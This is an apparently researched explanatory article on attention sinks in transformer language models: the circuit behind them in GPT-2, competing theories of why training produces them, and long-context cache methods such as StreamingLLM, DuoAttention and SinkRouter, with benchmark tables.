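GPT-2 doesn't have to infer the first position from the causal mask, because it adds a learned vector for each position, or position code, to the token's embedding. Its heads also add a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows how these parts produce a sink in the 124-million-parameter version.

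With both biases written out, the score from position $i$ to position $j$, before scaling, is

$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)\cdot(W_K x_j + b_K) = W_Q x_i \cdot W_K x_j + W_Q x_i \cdot b_K + b_Q \cdot W_K x_j + b_Q \cdot b_K$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The third, $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$, doesn't depend on $i$, so if it is large for one token, it raises that token's score for every query.

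The first feed-forward block turns the first token's position code into a vector with three massive entries, at coordinates 138, 378 and 447. The key matrices of later layers map this vector to a key that points in nearly the same direction as $b_Q$, so its dot product with $b_Q$ is large. The keys for the other positions point away from $b_Q$.

Ran-Milo and colleagues disabled each part on 300 texts of 40 tokens, drawn from film reviews, maths problems and code. They measured the average attention from the second half of each text to the first position, across most layers.

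| Change | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query bias set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position code replaced with the second | 0.017 |
| Processed codes of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 |
| Raw codes swapped at the same point | 0.557 |
| All position codes removed | 0.099 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 0.283 |
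| Three key-matrix columns for the massive entries set to zero | 0.367 |
| Three random columns set to zero | 0.563 |

Replacing the first code or swapping the processed codes completely removed the sink at the first position, judged against the 0.034 that evenly spread attention would give. Swapping the raw codes after the first feed-forward block had no effect, which shows that later layers rely on the processed version. The query bias and the three key columns matter less, because removing either one leaves a good part of the sink, so other parts must contribute. Skipping every feed-forward block disrupts far more than the sink, which makes that result harder to interpret.

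Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that other architectures must build their sinks differently, because models that lack any one of these parts still have sinks. Llama models have no query bias, some models with sinks have no feed-forward blocks, and others have no position encoding. The exact GPT-2 circuit therefore can't explain every sink, but the circuits in other models could still be similar to it. The researchers note that a constant feature in the residual stream could replace the missing query bias. In both GPT-2 and Llama, the sink's key is nearly constant and most queries share a component that matches it.

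### Choosing what to edit

Where to edit depends on how much of the network should change. The value and attention edits described earlier can be limited to one head, but editing the early layers that mark the first position or write the massive activation affects every later head.

Yona and colleagues made an early edit of this kind to stop repeated words from becoming sinks. They held one sink neuron at its normal value at every position except the first, which left the ordinary sink intact. Scores on five benchmarks changed by less than one point in Llama 2 7B. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, all five fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points, and in Llama 1 7B, one fell by 1.8 points.

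Shrinking the massive activation is a less reliable way to weaken a sink. After normalisation, an activation a tenth as large can produce almost the same key. The late block that normally cancels the massive activation also receives a normalised input, so it would probably still subtract the full amount and leave a large value of the opposite sign.

A fix for one model can fail in another. Replacing the first position code removes the sink in GPT-2, but Llama has no such code. Leaving out BOS works in Mistral-7B-v0.3 but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Even versions of one model may differ, since repeated ordinary words became sinks in the older Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1.

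It therefore helps to locate the circuit before editing it. Plotting the length of the first position's vector after each block, with and without BOS, shows which block writes the large values and whether they depend on the BOS embedding. If the length never jumps, the model may build sinks without massive activations, and the keys and queries are the better place to look.

None of this explains why particular tokens become sinks in a vision transformer. Vision transformers also have massive activations, but without a causal mask no patch is forced to attend only to itself, so an edit that relies on the first position's isolation cannot work.

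## Why training produces sinks

Nothing in the standard transformer design makes a head single out one token. Sinks must therefore come from training, either because they reduce the loss or because they accompany something else that does. Researchers have proposed several explanations, mostly for causal language models, and these five differ in what the sink should pass on:

| Explanation | What the sink is for | Expected payload |
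|---|---|---|
| Conditional silence | Letting a head add nothing where its function doesn't apply | Nothing |
| Limited mixing | Keeping the positions from blending together | Nothing, or a constant |
| Compression | Halting the exchange of information in the middle layers | Nothing |
| Reference point | Giving all positions a common vector to relate to | A constant |
| Rescaling | Turning a head's output up or down | Nothing |

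None of them predicts a payload specific to the input.

### Heads that need to stay silent

Attention weights sum to 1, so a head must attend somewhere even when it has nothing to contribute. Su and colleagues call this a widely discussed explanation of sinks. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* builds on it to explain how training produces sinks, using an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy.

Each sequence in this task begins with BOS. Each later token is sampled using only the one before it, with probabilities estimated from letter pairs in Shakespeare, except after three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space). After a trigger, the next token repeats the token before the trigger, so "a" followed by "t" leads to another "a".

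An ordinary next token depends only on the current token, so the feed-forward block can predict it alone. Copying requires information from the previous token, which only attention can provide. A causal model with one layer and one head learned to split the task this way. With the head's output set to zero, the model predicted ordinary tokens as well as before but copied worse than chance. At triggers, where the model had to copy, the head attended to the previous token. Elsewhere it attended mainly to BOS, which had the shortest value vector.

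The paper attributes attention sinks to mutual reinforcement between a token's attention and its shrinking value. Where the feed-forward block already predicts well, almost anything the head adds makes the prediction worse, so training shifts attention to the token whose value does the least harm. As that token gains attention, its value affects the output more, so training shrinks the value, which makes attending to the token even less harmful. In a simplified version of the model with a fixed, harmless sink value, the sink's score grows like $\tfrac12 \log t$ with training time $t$, so the ratio of its attention to another token's grows like $\sqrt{t}$.

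The trained model behaved in much the same way. Its errors were close to zero after about 1,000 steps, but the scores for BOS kept rising and the BOS value kept shrinking long after that. Checkpoints of OLMo-7B, a causal language model, show a similar pattern in layer 24. The value vectors of the sink tokens shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the first token's scores rose roughly logarithmically. Most of these measurements come from a single six-word prompt, so they illustrate the account but are only a weak test of it.

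The paper acknowledges that its theory allows a stable solution without a large sink, although its trained models developed one. In the simplified model, BOS can have a value that cancels whatever the head takes from the other tokens, however little attention BOS gets. This is possible because the model assumes that every input contains the same mix of tokens. In real text the mix varies, so BOS, which has the same value every time, couldn't cancel the other tokens' contribution.

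### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that for one task of this kind a softmax model has no alternative. Each sequence has BOS in first position and one trigger at a random position $j$. Every token except BOS also has random content. The correct output is

$$y_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k & \text{if } i = j \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

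The head must average the tokens after BOS when it reaches the trigger and output zero everywhere else. The theorem for a single layer says that if the largest error over all inputs is small enough, the head must give BOS nearly all its attention at every position except the trigger, for almost all inputs. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. BOS can attend only to itself, and its output must be zero, so its value vector must be close to zero.
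2. If the second token isn't the trigger, the output there combines BOS's value with the token's own value. BOS's value is too small to cancel anything, so the token's weight times its value must also be close to zero. A similar argument covers later positions.
3. If the head still gave ordinary tokens a substantial share of attention at these positions, the value matrix would have to map those tokens to nearly zero.
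4. The same tokens can also come before a trigger, where the output must include their content. If the value matrix had erased it, two sequences with different correct answers would get nearly the same output.

BOS is the only position left to attend to. The result therefore includes a near-zero payload, although this follows from the requirement that BOS itself output zero.

The proof depends on normalisation. The proof holds for any form of attention in which the weights at each position add up to at least some fixed positive amount and adding a token never increases another token's weight. ReLU attention, which gives negative scores a weight of zero, breaks the first condition because all the weights can be zero at once. Ran-Milo constructed a ReLU model that solves the task perfectly with no attention to BOS outside the trigger position. Trained ReLU models also solved it without sinks,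 while softmax models with the same settings developed strong ones. In Bigram-Backcopy, replacing softmax with ReLU also prevented sinks.

The theorem covers single-head attention layers without feed-forward blocks or residual connections, so it doesn't show that language models need sinks. A real model could use another component to cancel a head's unwanted output. The guarantee for several layers is much weaker. For almost all inputs whose trigger isn't the second token, at least one layer has a sink at some position other than the trigger. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head gave BOS almost no attention while others had clear sinks.

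The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B does something very similar to this task, so the argument probably applies to heads like it. The prediction of an empty payload also fits the value edits in Qwen3-8B's strong sink heads. But an empty payload can't explain what the first token contributes to the heads with weaker sinks.

### Slowing the spread of information

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep deep models with long contexts from mixing information across positions too much. Attention averages information from different positions, and repeating this across the layers makes the representations at those positions more alike.

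They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

The sum runs over every route the change can take from $i$ to $j$. At each layer, the change either moves to another position or stays where it is. $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. The factor $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{ab}$ is the total attention from position $a$ to position $b$ across all $H$ heads in layer $\ell$. When $a = b$, it includes an extra $1/H$ for the residual connection, which lets a change stay at the same position.

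For example, take two layers with one head each and ask how much token 2 can affect token 3. The change can move in the second layer or in the first, so there are two routes:

$$\bar\alpha_{32}\,\bar\alpha_{22} + \bar\alpha_{33}\,\bar\alpha_{32}$$

If each position spreads its attention evenly, the bound is $0.33 \times 1.5 + 1.33 \times 0.33 = 0.94$. If each position gives BOS 90% of its attention and divides the rest evenly, the bound is $0.05 \times 1.1 + 1.05 \times 0.05 = 0.11$. The sink makes the bound almost nine times smaller because BOS never attends to token 2 and so can't pass the change on.

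The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a word can also change where other tokens attend. It also gives only an upper limit on sensitivity, and reducing that limit doesn't guarantee that actual sensitivity falls.

A shorter sink value doesn't make the bound smaller, because BOS contributes nothing that depends on token 2 in any case. Limited mixing is therefore compatible with a sink that adds a constant vector as well as one that adds nothing, though Barbero and colleagues describe the sink as an approximate no-op. In a vision transformer, a sink patch can attend to other patches, so it limits mixing only if its value hardly depends on them.

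Whether a sink can keep positions from becoming alike depends on the architecture. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) reviews a result for attention without the transformer's other parts, where token vectors converge exponentially fast if all tokens can reach one common token, directly or through others. A sink can preserve differences in a real transformer only because of the residual stream. Lee concludes that sinks may help slow this convergence, but that research has not settled the matter.

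### The one-word test and the context-length test

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B with a paragraph about Shakespeare. They changed "greatest" to "best" in one sentence, without changing the number of tokens, and measured how much the representations changed at each position and layer. The effect stayed fairly contained with BOS in front, but without it attention was smoother and the change spread much more widely.

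The result fits the theory, but removing BOS may do more than remove a sink. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with BOS always in first position, and removing it ruined the models' predictions. In a version that also blocked attention between documents, the loss rose from 2.67 to 7.78. If Gemma 7B depends on BOS as heavily, the test compares a working model with a broken one, which might be more sensitive to a changed word for reasons other than the missing sink.

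Mistral-7B-v0.3 would be a fairer choice because it loses its sinks without BOS but still predicts short texts well. If a one-word change also spread further in Mistral without BOS, damage from the missing token would be a much less likely explanation. Another option is to keep BOS but block attention to it in a few layers, checking the loss each time.

The training experiments avoid this problem because they don't remove anything from a finished model. Barbero and colleagues trained causal models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Models trained on longer texts developed more sinks, and those trained on 128-token texts had almost none. All the models reached similar validation losses.

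This is the best evidence for limited mixing, since longer contexts give each position more tokens to mix with. It is also hard to explain by conditional silence, because a head in a 128-token text must often have nothing to contribute, and if silence required a sink, these models should have had sinks too. Perhaps their heads were never completely silent, or their sinks were too weak to be counted.

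Text length also changes the first position's share of the predictions, which is 1/128 in a 128-token text and 1/2,048 in a 2,048-token text. The interference that Peng and colleagues describe, between predicting the second token and serving as a sink, would therefore be stronger in short texts. Leaving the first prediction out of the loss at each context length would test this.

The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models. The Llama 3.1 family fits this prediction, but most of the other model families discussed earlier showed no clear trend with size.

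### Compression in the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connect sinks to another pattern in causal language models. If you stack the residual stream vectors of a text into a matrix, with one row per token, the middle layers often have most of the matrix's total squared length along a single direction. The researchers measure this with an entropy,

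$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the $j$th singular value and $p_j$ is the share of the squared length along the corresponding direction. Low entropy means that a few directions hold nearly everything. The "compression valley" is the drop in entropy through the middle layers.

They proved that a massive activation is enough to cause such a drop. Let $M$ be the squared length of BOS's vector, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and $a$ the share of $R$ that lies along BOS's direction. Then

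$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + aR, \qquad p_1 \ge \frac{M + aR}{M + R}$$

Suppose BOS has length 1,000, and the other 99 tokens have length 10 and are all orthogonal to it. Then $M$ is 1,000,000, $R$ is 9,900 and $a$ is 0, so one direction holds at least 99% of the squared length. The entropy can't exceed about 0.10 nats, compared with a maximum of 4.61 for 100 tokens.

In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, BOS's vector grew sharply, entropy dropped and sinks increased at about the same depth. Changes in the vector's length from layer to layer had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy but only 0.58 with changes in sink rate. The researchers got more informative results in Llama 3 8B by removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to BOS, which kept BOS's vector within twice the length of other tokens' vectors. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead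 of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate, which had been between 0.85 and 1, fell to zero.

They mention exceptions in which sinks remained after the compression disappeared. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models that had many sinks but much smaller activations. Compression and sinks therefore often have a common cause, but sinks can form without compression.

From the timing, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three stages:

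- **Mixing:** In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention is broad and tokens exchange information.
- **Compression:** From there to about 85% of the depth, BOS's vector dominates the matrix, and heads attend to BOS and add little.
- **Refinement:** In the last layers, the other tokens' vectors catch up in length, and many heads attend to specific positions, such as the current or previous token.

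Tokens exchange information mainly before the sinks form, and the sinks then limit further exchange. BOS neither collects information nor passes it on here, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens and its value is reportedly near zero.

"Compression" is also a misleading word for what the entropy measures. In the example above, the entropy would be tiny even if the other 99 vectors were all perpendicular to one another and nothing had been lost from any of them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that $aR$ was small compared with $M$, so BOS's row causes nearly all of the drop. In most current models, normalisation also stops BOS from dominating the input to each block. Recomputing the entropy without the BOS row would show whether the text's own representations become simpler.

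*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that massive activations keep a stable direction after they form, which makes representations less diverse and constrains later attention. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer and found that classification usually worked best between 25% and 75% of the depth, while next-word prediction improved until the end. This fits the idea that the middle layers simplify the text, but late layers might be worse for classification only because they specialise in choosing the next word.

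The sinks in the middle layers also depend on the prompt. Across 20,000 web texts, attention to BOS varied most in the middle and late layers, while early mixing stayed nearly constant. Conditional silence predicts this variation, because a head's function applies only in some texts.

### A fixed reference point

Attention compares vectors by their directions. In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue that sinks serve as fixed points, which a model needs to keep those directions consistent. In their account, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models use mainly the first token as a fixed point, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2 use several tokens, and the bidirectional models BERT and XLM-RoBERTa use tokens at both ends of the text.

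Attention to a reference token can orient the other tokens only if that token's value vector is long enough to matter and the same for every input. Researchers measured this by calculating the cosine similarity between the reference token's value vector and the change that attention makes to the other tokens' vectors.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
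| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The XLM-RoBERTa figures fit the idea fairly well, but in Llama the similarity is highest in the first layer and much lower in the middle layers, which usually have the most sinks. Values so close to 0.50 in two different models may also be an artefact of the measure, since unrelated vectors with thousands of entries normally have a similarity near zero. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a negligible update could score as high as a large one.

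The explanation of why the first token becomes the reference is weaker still. Ruscio and colleagues argue that the first token has an advantage because rotary position encoding doesn't rotate it. But position affects rotary scores only through the distance between two tokens, so numbering the positions from 100 instead of 0 would rotate the first token and leave every score the same. Small models without any position encoding also developed first-token sinks.

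The value edits in vision transformers and the robot model are the better evidence for a constant payload. They show that later layers depend on a nearly constant vector, but that vector could be a learned bias rather than a reference. To establish that it is a reference, a test would have to show that later heads compare tokens with it.

### Rescaling by outliers

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that extreme values help a model control the size of its other values. In attention, raising the sink's score lowers all the other weights by the same factor, so a no-op sink can reduce a head's output without changing the relative weights of the other tokens.

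RMSNorm allows something similar within a single vector. It leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged because the root mean square is 1. It divides (1, 1, 1, 7) by its root mean square of 3.61, so the one large entry reduces each of the others to 0.28. The paper uses the term "residual sinks" for dimensions that stay large in a stable pattern across inputs.

For attention sinks, this is almost the same as conditional silence, except that intermediate settings matter too. That could help explain why many heads in Llama 3.1 8B have moderate average attention to the first token, but only checking the attention weights at individual positions would show whether those heads use intermediate settings.

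The main evidence in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* comes from models with another way to scale attention. Qwen3-Next, which has a gate on its attention output, has weaker sinks than the other models compared. This supports the rescaling explanation, but the conditional silence explanation predicts the same result, because a gate can also shut a head off.

GPT-OSS is a more disputed case. Its heads have a learned sink score that takes up attention without belonging to any token. The paper reports that GPT-OSS has no attention sinks on real tokens and no massive activations, but still has residual sinks. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found both BOS sinks and massive activations in GPT-OSS 20B. They suggest that the model still needs BOS to supply a bias because the learned score has no value vector. If they are right, rescaling can't be the only function of BOS in that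 model.

### Which explanations can hold together

Conditional silence, rescaling and limited mixing can occur together. A head that gives most of its attention to a sink with a near-zero value vector adds less at the position attending to the sink, and when many heads do this, information spreads more slowly through the network. Researchers disagree about which of these effects makes training produce the sink.

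The one-layer model trained on Bigram-Backcopy formed a sink through mutual reinforcement within a single head, so sinks can form without any danger of too much mixing across layers. Results from the 128-token models suggest that the need for heads to be inactive doesn't always produce strong sinks, at least in small models. Both this need and the danger of too much mixing may therefore contribute to sinks in large language models. Training models of different depths on Bigram-Backcopy, each with short and long sequences, would help separate the two effects.

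The compression explanation describes what massive activations do to the representation matrix in many current models, and it is compatible with all the other explanations. The reference-point and silence explanations conflict if both are meant to explain the same head at the same positions, because a reference point requires a substantial payload and silence requires almost none. They could still apply to different heads, as the two groups of sinks in DINOv2-G suggest.

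A payload with content would work against limited mixing, since it would spread information from some tokens to all the others. Training can still produce such a payload when the task rewards it, as in Fesser and colleagues' broadcast task. If a donor swap reveals one, the sink probably formed because other positions need the information in the payload.

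## Keeping sink tokens when the context is long

A trained model that relies on a sink needs access to it at every later position. The simplest way to save memory in a long text is to drop the oldest tokens first, but this usually removes the sink, since it is usually the oldest token.

### The key-value cache

When a causal language model generates text, each new token attends to all the earlier ones. The causal mask keeps the keys and values of those earlier tokens from changing, so serving software computes them once and stores them in a key-value cache.

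The cache grows with the text. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values, and every key or value has 128 entries of 2 bytes. One token therefore takes up

$$32 \times 8 \times 2 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

Xiao, Tang and colleagues calculated in *DuoAttention* (2024) that caching a context of about a million tokens takes 137 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. The model also has to read the cache for every token it generates, so long contexts slow it down.

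A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent tokens, holds memory and time constant. But in 2023, Xiao, Tian and colleagues found that predictions collapsed in several models as soon as the first tokens left the window. Recomputing the whole window for each new token avoided the collapse, presumably because the oldest token in the window then has nothing before it and becomes a new sink. But this is far too slow for practical use.

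### What dropping the first token does to the softmax

At position 4 in the earlier four-token example, the first token accounts for 45.15 of the softmax denominator of 50.17. Dropping it makes the other three weights grow tenfold:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Output, near-zero sink value | Output, large sink value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | (0.10, 0.07) | (1.88, −0.82) |
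| First token dropped | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.80) |

When attention to the sink is removed, a head with a no-op sink adds a vector about nine times as long as the near-zero one it should add, while a head with a broadcast sink loses the vector it was supposed to add. Dropping the sink token does this in every head at once and at every later position. Since either kind of sink could lead to the collapse, the collapse shows that a model needs its sink but not which kind of sink it is.

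### StreamingLLM

Xiao, Tian and colleagues' solution, StreamingLLM, changes only what the cache keeps:

1. Keep the keys and values of the first four tokens permanently.
2. Fill the rest of the cache with the most recent tokens, dropping the oldest of these whenever a new one arrives.
3. Number the tokens by their place in the cache, not in the text. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 while the model processes token 9, the positions are 0 to 7.

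The third step keeps the distance to the sink within the range covered in training. With rotary position encoding, this requires storing the keys before rotation and rotating them again at each step.

The table shows perplexity on 400,000 tokens from books. The cache, including the initial tokens, held 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 and 2,048 for the other models.

| Initial tokens kept | Llama 2 7B | MPT-7B | Falcon-7B | Pythia-12B |
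|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,359.95 | 460.29 | 17.90 | 21.62 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 12.12 | 11.95 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.12 | 12.09 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.12 | 12.09 |
| 8 | 9.54 | 14.98 | 12.12 | 12.02 |

Only Llama 2 needed four initial tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues suggest that models use several initial tokens because their training texts had no consistent first token, but this doesn't explain why one was enough for the other three models. The damage from keeping none also varied widely between models, so measuring it is worthwhile before assuming that a plain sliding window will fail in a particular model.

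With four initial tokens kept, models from all four families maintained a stable perplexity over more than 4 million tokens. StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times faster per token than recomputing the window, but this figure does not compare it with ordinary attention using a full cache. According to MIT HAN Lab, Intel and Hugging Face added the method to their software in 2023, and NVIDIA followed in January 2024.

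### The line-break test

Xiao, Tian and colleagues tested whether the first tokens matter because of their content or their position. They replaced the first four tokens of a 65,000-token book with line breaks and measured the perplexity of Llama 2 13B.

| Cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 recent tokens | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 tokens and 1,020 recent ones | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and 1,020 recent tokens | 5.60 |

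Four line breaks at the start of the text worked nearly as well as the original words, so position matters far more than content. This is strong evidence that these sinks don't pass on important information about the opening of the text. They also can't summarize the later text, because the causal mask prevents them from attending to it.

But the test doesn't rule out a constant broadcast. In Llama models, almost any token in first position ends up with nearly the same normalised vector, so a line break would have nearly the same value vector as the word it replaced. Any later layers that depend on that vector would still receive it. A better test would keep the sink's key in the cache and set its value to zero. If perplexity stayed low, the model would need the sink only as a place to put attention.

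### What leaves the window is lost

StreamingLLM keeps the text fluent, but it doesn't extend the model's memory. Xiao, Tian and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct on questions whose answers appeared a fixed distance back in the text. The columns give the cache size, including four initial tokens.

| Distance to the answer | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 tokens | 85.80% | 84.60% | 81.15% | 77.65% |
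| 1,840 tokens | 75.30% | 77.15% | 76.40% | 73.80% |
| 2,300 tokens | 0% | 61.60% | 50.10% | 40.50% |
| 4,600 tokens | 0% | 0% | 62.75% | 46.90% |
| 9,200 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45.70% |
| 18,400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy drops to zero once the answer has left the cache. Larger caches help the model find distant answers but make it somewhat worse at finding recent ones.

*Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) found that the retrieval limit of Mistral 7B v0.1 lies between 4,089 and 4,098 tokens, almost exactly the length of the 4,096-token window the model was designed with. In theory, information could travel further than one window, because a recent token may have picked up something from an older one in an earlier layer. The model's theoretical reach by this route is about 131,000 tokens.

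Losing the start of the prompt can also lower scores on fairly short inputs. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 18.7 when given the first and last 1,750 tokens, but 11.6 with StreamingLLM's 4 initial and 3,496 recent tokens. Keeping 1,750 initial tokens in StreamingLLM raised the score to 18.2. Evidently, the extra tokens matter for their content, unlike the first four, which matter mainly as sinks.

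Perplexity is a poor way to test a cache policy because most words in a book are predictable from the text just before them. A model can have low perplexity even if it has lost the earlier text a user might ask about.

### Separating heads that need the whole context

A head that attends only to the sink and to recent tokens loses little when its cache omits the tokens in between. DuoAttention therefore keeps the full cache only for the heads that need it, which Xiao, Tang and colleagues call retrieval heads. For the others, called streaming heads, it keeps only the sinks and a window of recent tokens.

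To tell them apart, the method gives each set of keys and values a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two kinds of attention:

$$\alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{sinks and recent tokens only}$$

The gates start at 1 and the model's own weights stay fixed. The training texts contain ten random 32-word passkeys that the model has to repeat at the end. The loss penalises any change in the model's final states while it repeats the passkeys, and a second term pushes all the gates towards zero. A gate stays high only if restricting its head would damage retrieval. After 2,000 steps, a cutoff on the gate values sorts the heads into the two groups.

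DuoAttention gave a full cache to 25% of heads in a long-context Llama 2 7B and 50% in a long-context Llama 3 8B. Both models found a fact hidden in a long text about as well as they did with full attention, and Llama 3 did so in texts of up to about a million tokens. In separate measurements, DuoAttention reduced memory by up to 2.55 times in Llama 2 7B and 1.67 times in Llama 3 8B. When half the heads in Llama 3 70B had a full cache, accuracy on the programming test MBPP was 47.09%, compared with 47.85% for full attention and 5.57% for StreamingLLM with the same amount of memory.

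Choosing heads by their attention patterns worked considerably worse than training the gates. This agrees with the experiments on idle heads, where attention to the first token was usually not the best way to identify heads the model didn't need.

A streaming head could be idle, broadcast the sink's constant vector, or draw useful information from the last few words, so a low gate doesn't show that a head is a no-op. The gates also depend on the passkey task, so a head that uses distant text in some other way, such as tracking a document's style, might end up in the wrong group.

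### Skipping heads that attend to the sink

If a head attends mostly to a sink with a near-zero value, the software could skip the head's calculation and use zero as its output. *SinkRouter* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this separately for each generated token. Before loading the rest of the cache, the method computes the cosine similarity between the current query and the first token's key. In current models, several heads share each set of keys and values, so the method averages the similarity over those heads. If the average exceeds a threshold, all of them output zero.

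They set the threshold to skip about 60% of these groups and compared the result with methods with a similar memory budget. One of these, H2O, keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far. The scores are for Llama 3.1 8B on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks.

| Method | Average | Finding a passage | Completing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 50.58 | 99.50 | 64.73 |
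| H2O | 50.61 | 99.50 | 64.81 |
| SinkRouter | 49.89 | 99.50 | 64.24 |
| StreamingLLM | 32.82 | 36.50 | 65.03 |

StreamingLLM did as well as full attention at completing code, which depends mostly on nearby text, but lost most of its ability to find a passage. SinkRouter lost little on either task, except in Yi-9B-200K, where the score for finding a passage fell from 59.5 to 50.5. H2O did very well here but failed to find hidden facts in Xiao, Tang and colleagues' tests, so its performance seems to depend on the set-up.

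SinkRouter made generation up to 2.03 times faster with a context of 512,000 tokens, but gained little below 64,000. It doesn't shrink the cache, because a later token may need the groups that the current one skips.

These results are good evidence that many sink-dominated heads in causal models contribute little. The theory behind the method is weaker. Liu, Qi and colleagues aim to detect heads that give the first token more than 65% of their attention, but the remaining 35% could still add a vector up to 0.35 times as long as the longest value vector. In practice that attention is spread thinly over thousands of tokens, whose values may largely cancel. The method also processes the prompt with full attention and skips heads only while generating the answer. Skipping the same heads while processing the prompt might reduce performance more.

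### Sliding windows against linear attention

Linear attention is another way to limit memory. It replaces the cache with a matrix $S$ of fixed size, which each token updates:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t\,\phi(q_t)$$

Here the function $\phi$ transforms keys and queries. Without a softmax, the weights needn't sum to one, but everything the layer retains from earlier tokens has to fit in $S$. Several methods convert trained models to linear attention with some additional training, which takes far less compute than training a new model.

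In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (August 2026) compared such conversions with a sliding window plus four sink tokens, which needs no training. They point out that most earlier comparisons had used a window without sink tokens, which made the baseline a broken one.

On six short benchmarks, a window of 64 tokens (including the sinks) preserved 99.0% of the original models' average score and 93.2% of their MMLU score. The best conversion preserved 99.1% and 92.4%. The window's advantage on MMLU may not be real, because the reported scores for QwQ-32B with the window are probably wrong. They are identical to its scores with full attention on all six benchmarks, yet the same window reduced its GSM8K score from 74.0% to 0.1%. Without QwQ-32B, the window's MMLU figure would be about 92.5%.

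The differences are much larger when the model must write an answer or search a long text. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B. The LoLCATs conversion combines linear attention with a small sliding window.

| Test | Full attention | 512-token window with sinks | LoLCATs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 50.8% | 49.2% | 0.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 34.8% | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| One hidden fact in 4,000 tokens | 99.8% | 23.0% | 5.8% |
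| RULER (long-text retrieval and counting) | 98.9% | 24.5% | 0.9% |

The window clearly beats LoLCATs but remains far below full attention at retrieval. If the hidden fact is equally likely to be anywhere, a 512-token window contains it about one time in eight, so some of the 23% is luck. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the 512-token window scored 17.4 on LongBench, below the 27.3 scored by a conversion called QRWKV6.

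*Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025) had already found that existing conversion methods combining linear attention with sliding-window attention relied almost entirely on the sliding window.

A conversion method published in September 2026 does much better, although it isn't a direct reply. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) kept full attention in every fourth layer of two 36-layer models and converted the rest. They trained each converted model on its own output, with the original model scoring every token, so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes. With 3 billion training tokens in total, both converted models matched the originals at retrieval in texts of up to 32,000 tokens and retained 83% and 93% of their mathematical reasoning scores.

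This doesn't overturn the August result, because Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues left out models that keep some full-attention layers. The nine full-attention layers have direct access to the whole text, and their cache still grows with its length. A fair comparison would keep the same nine layers and use a sliding window with sinks in the other 27.

### Sinks in newer long-context models

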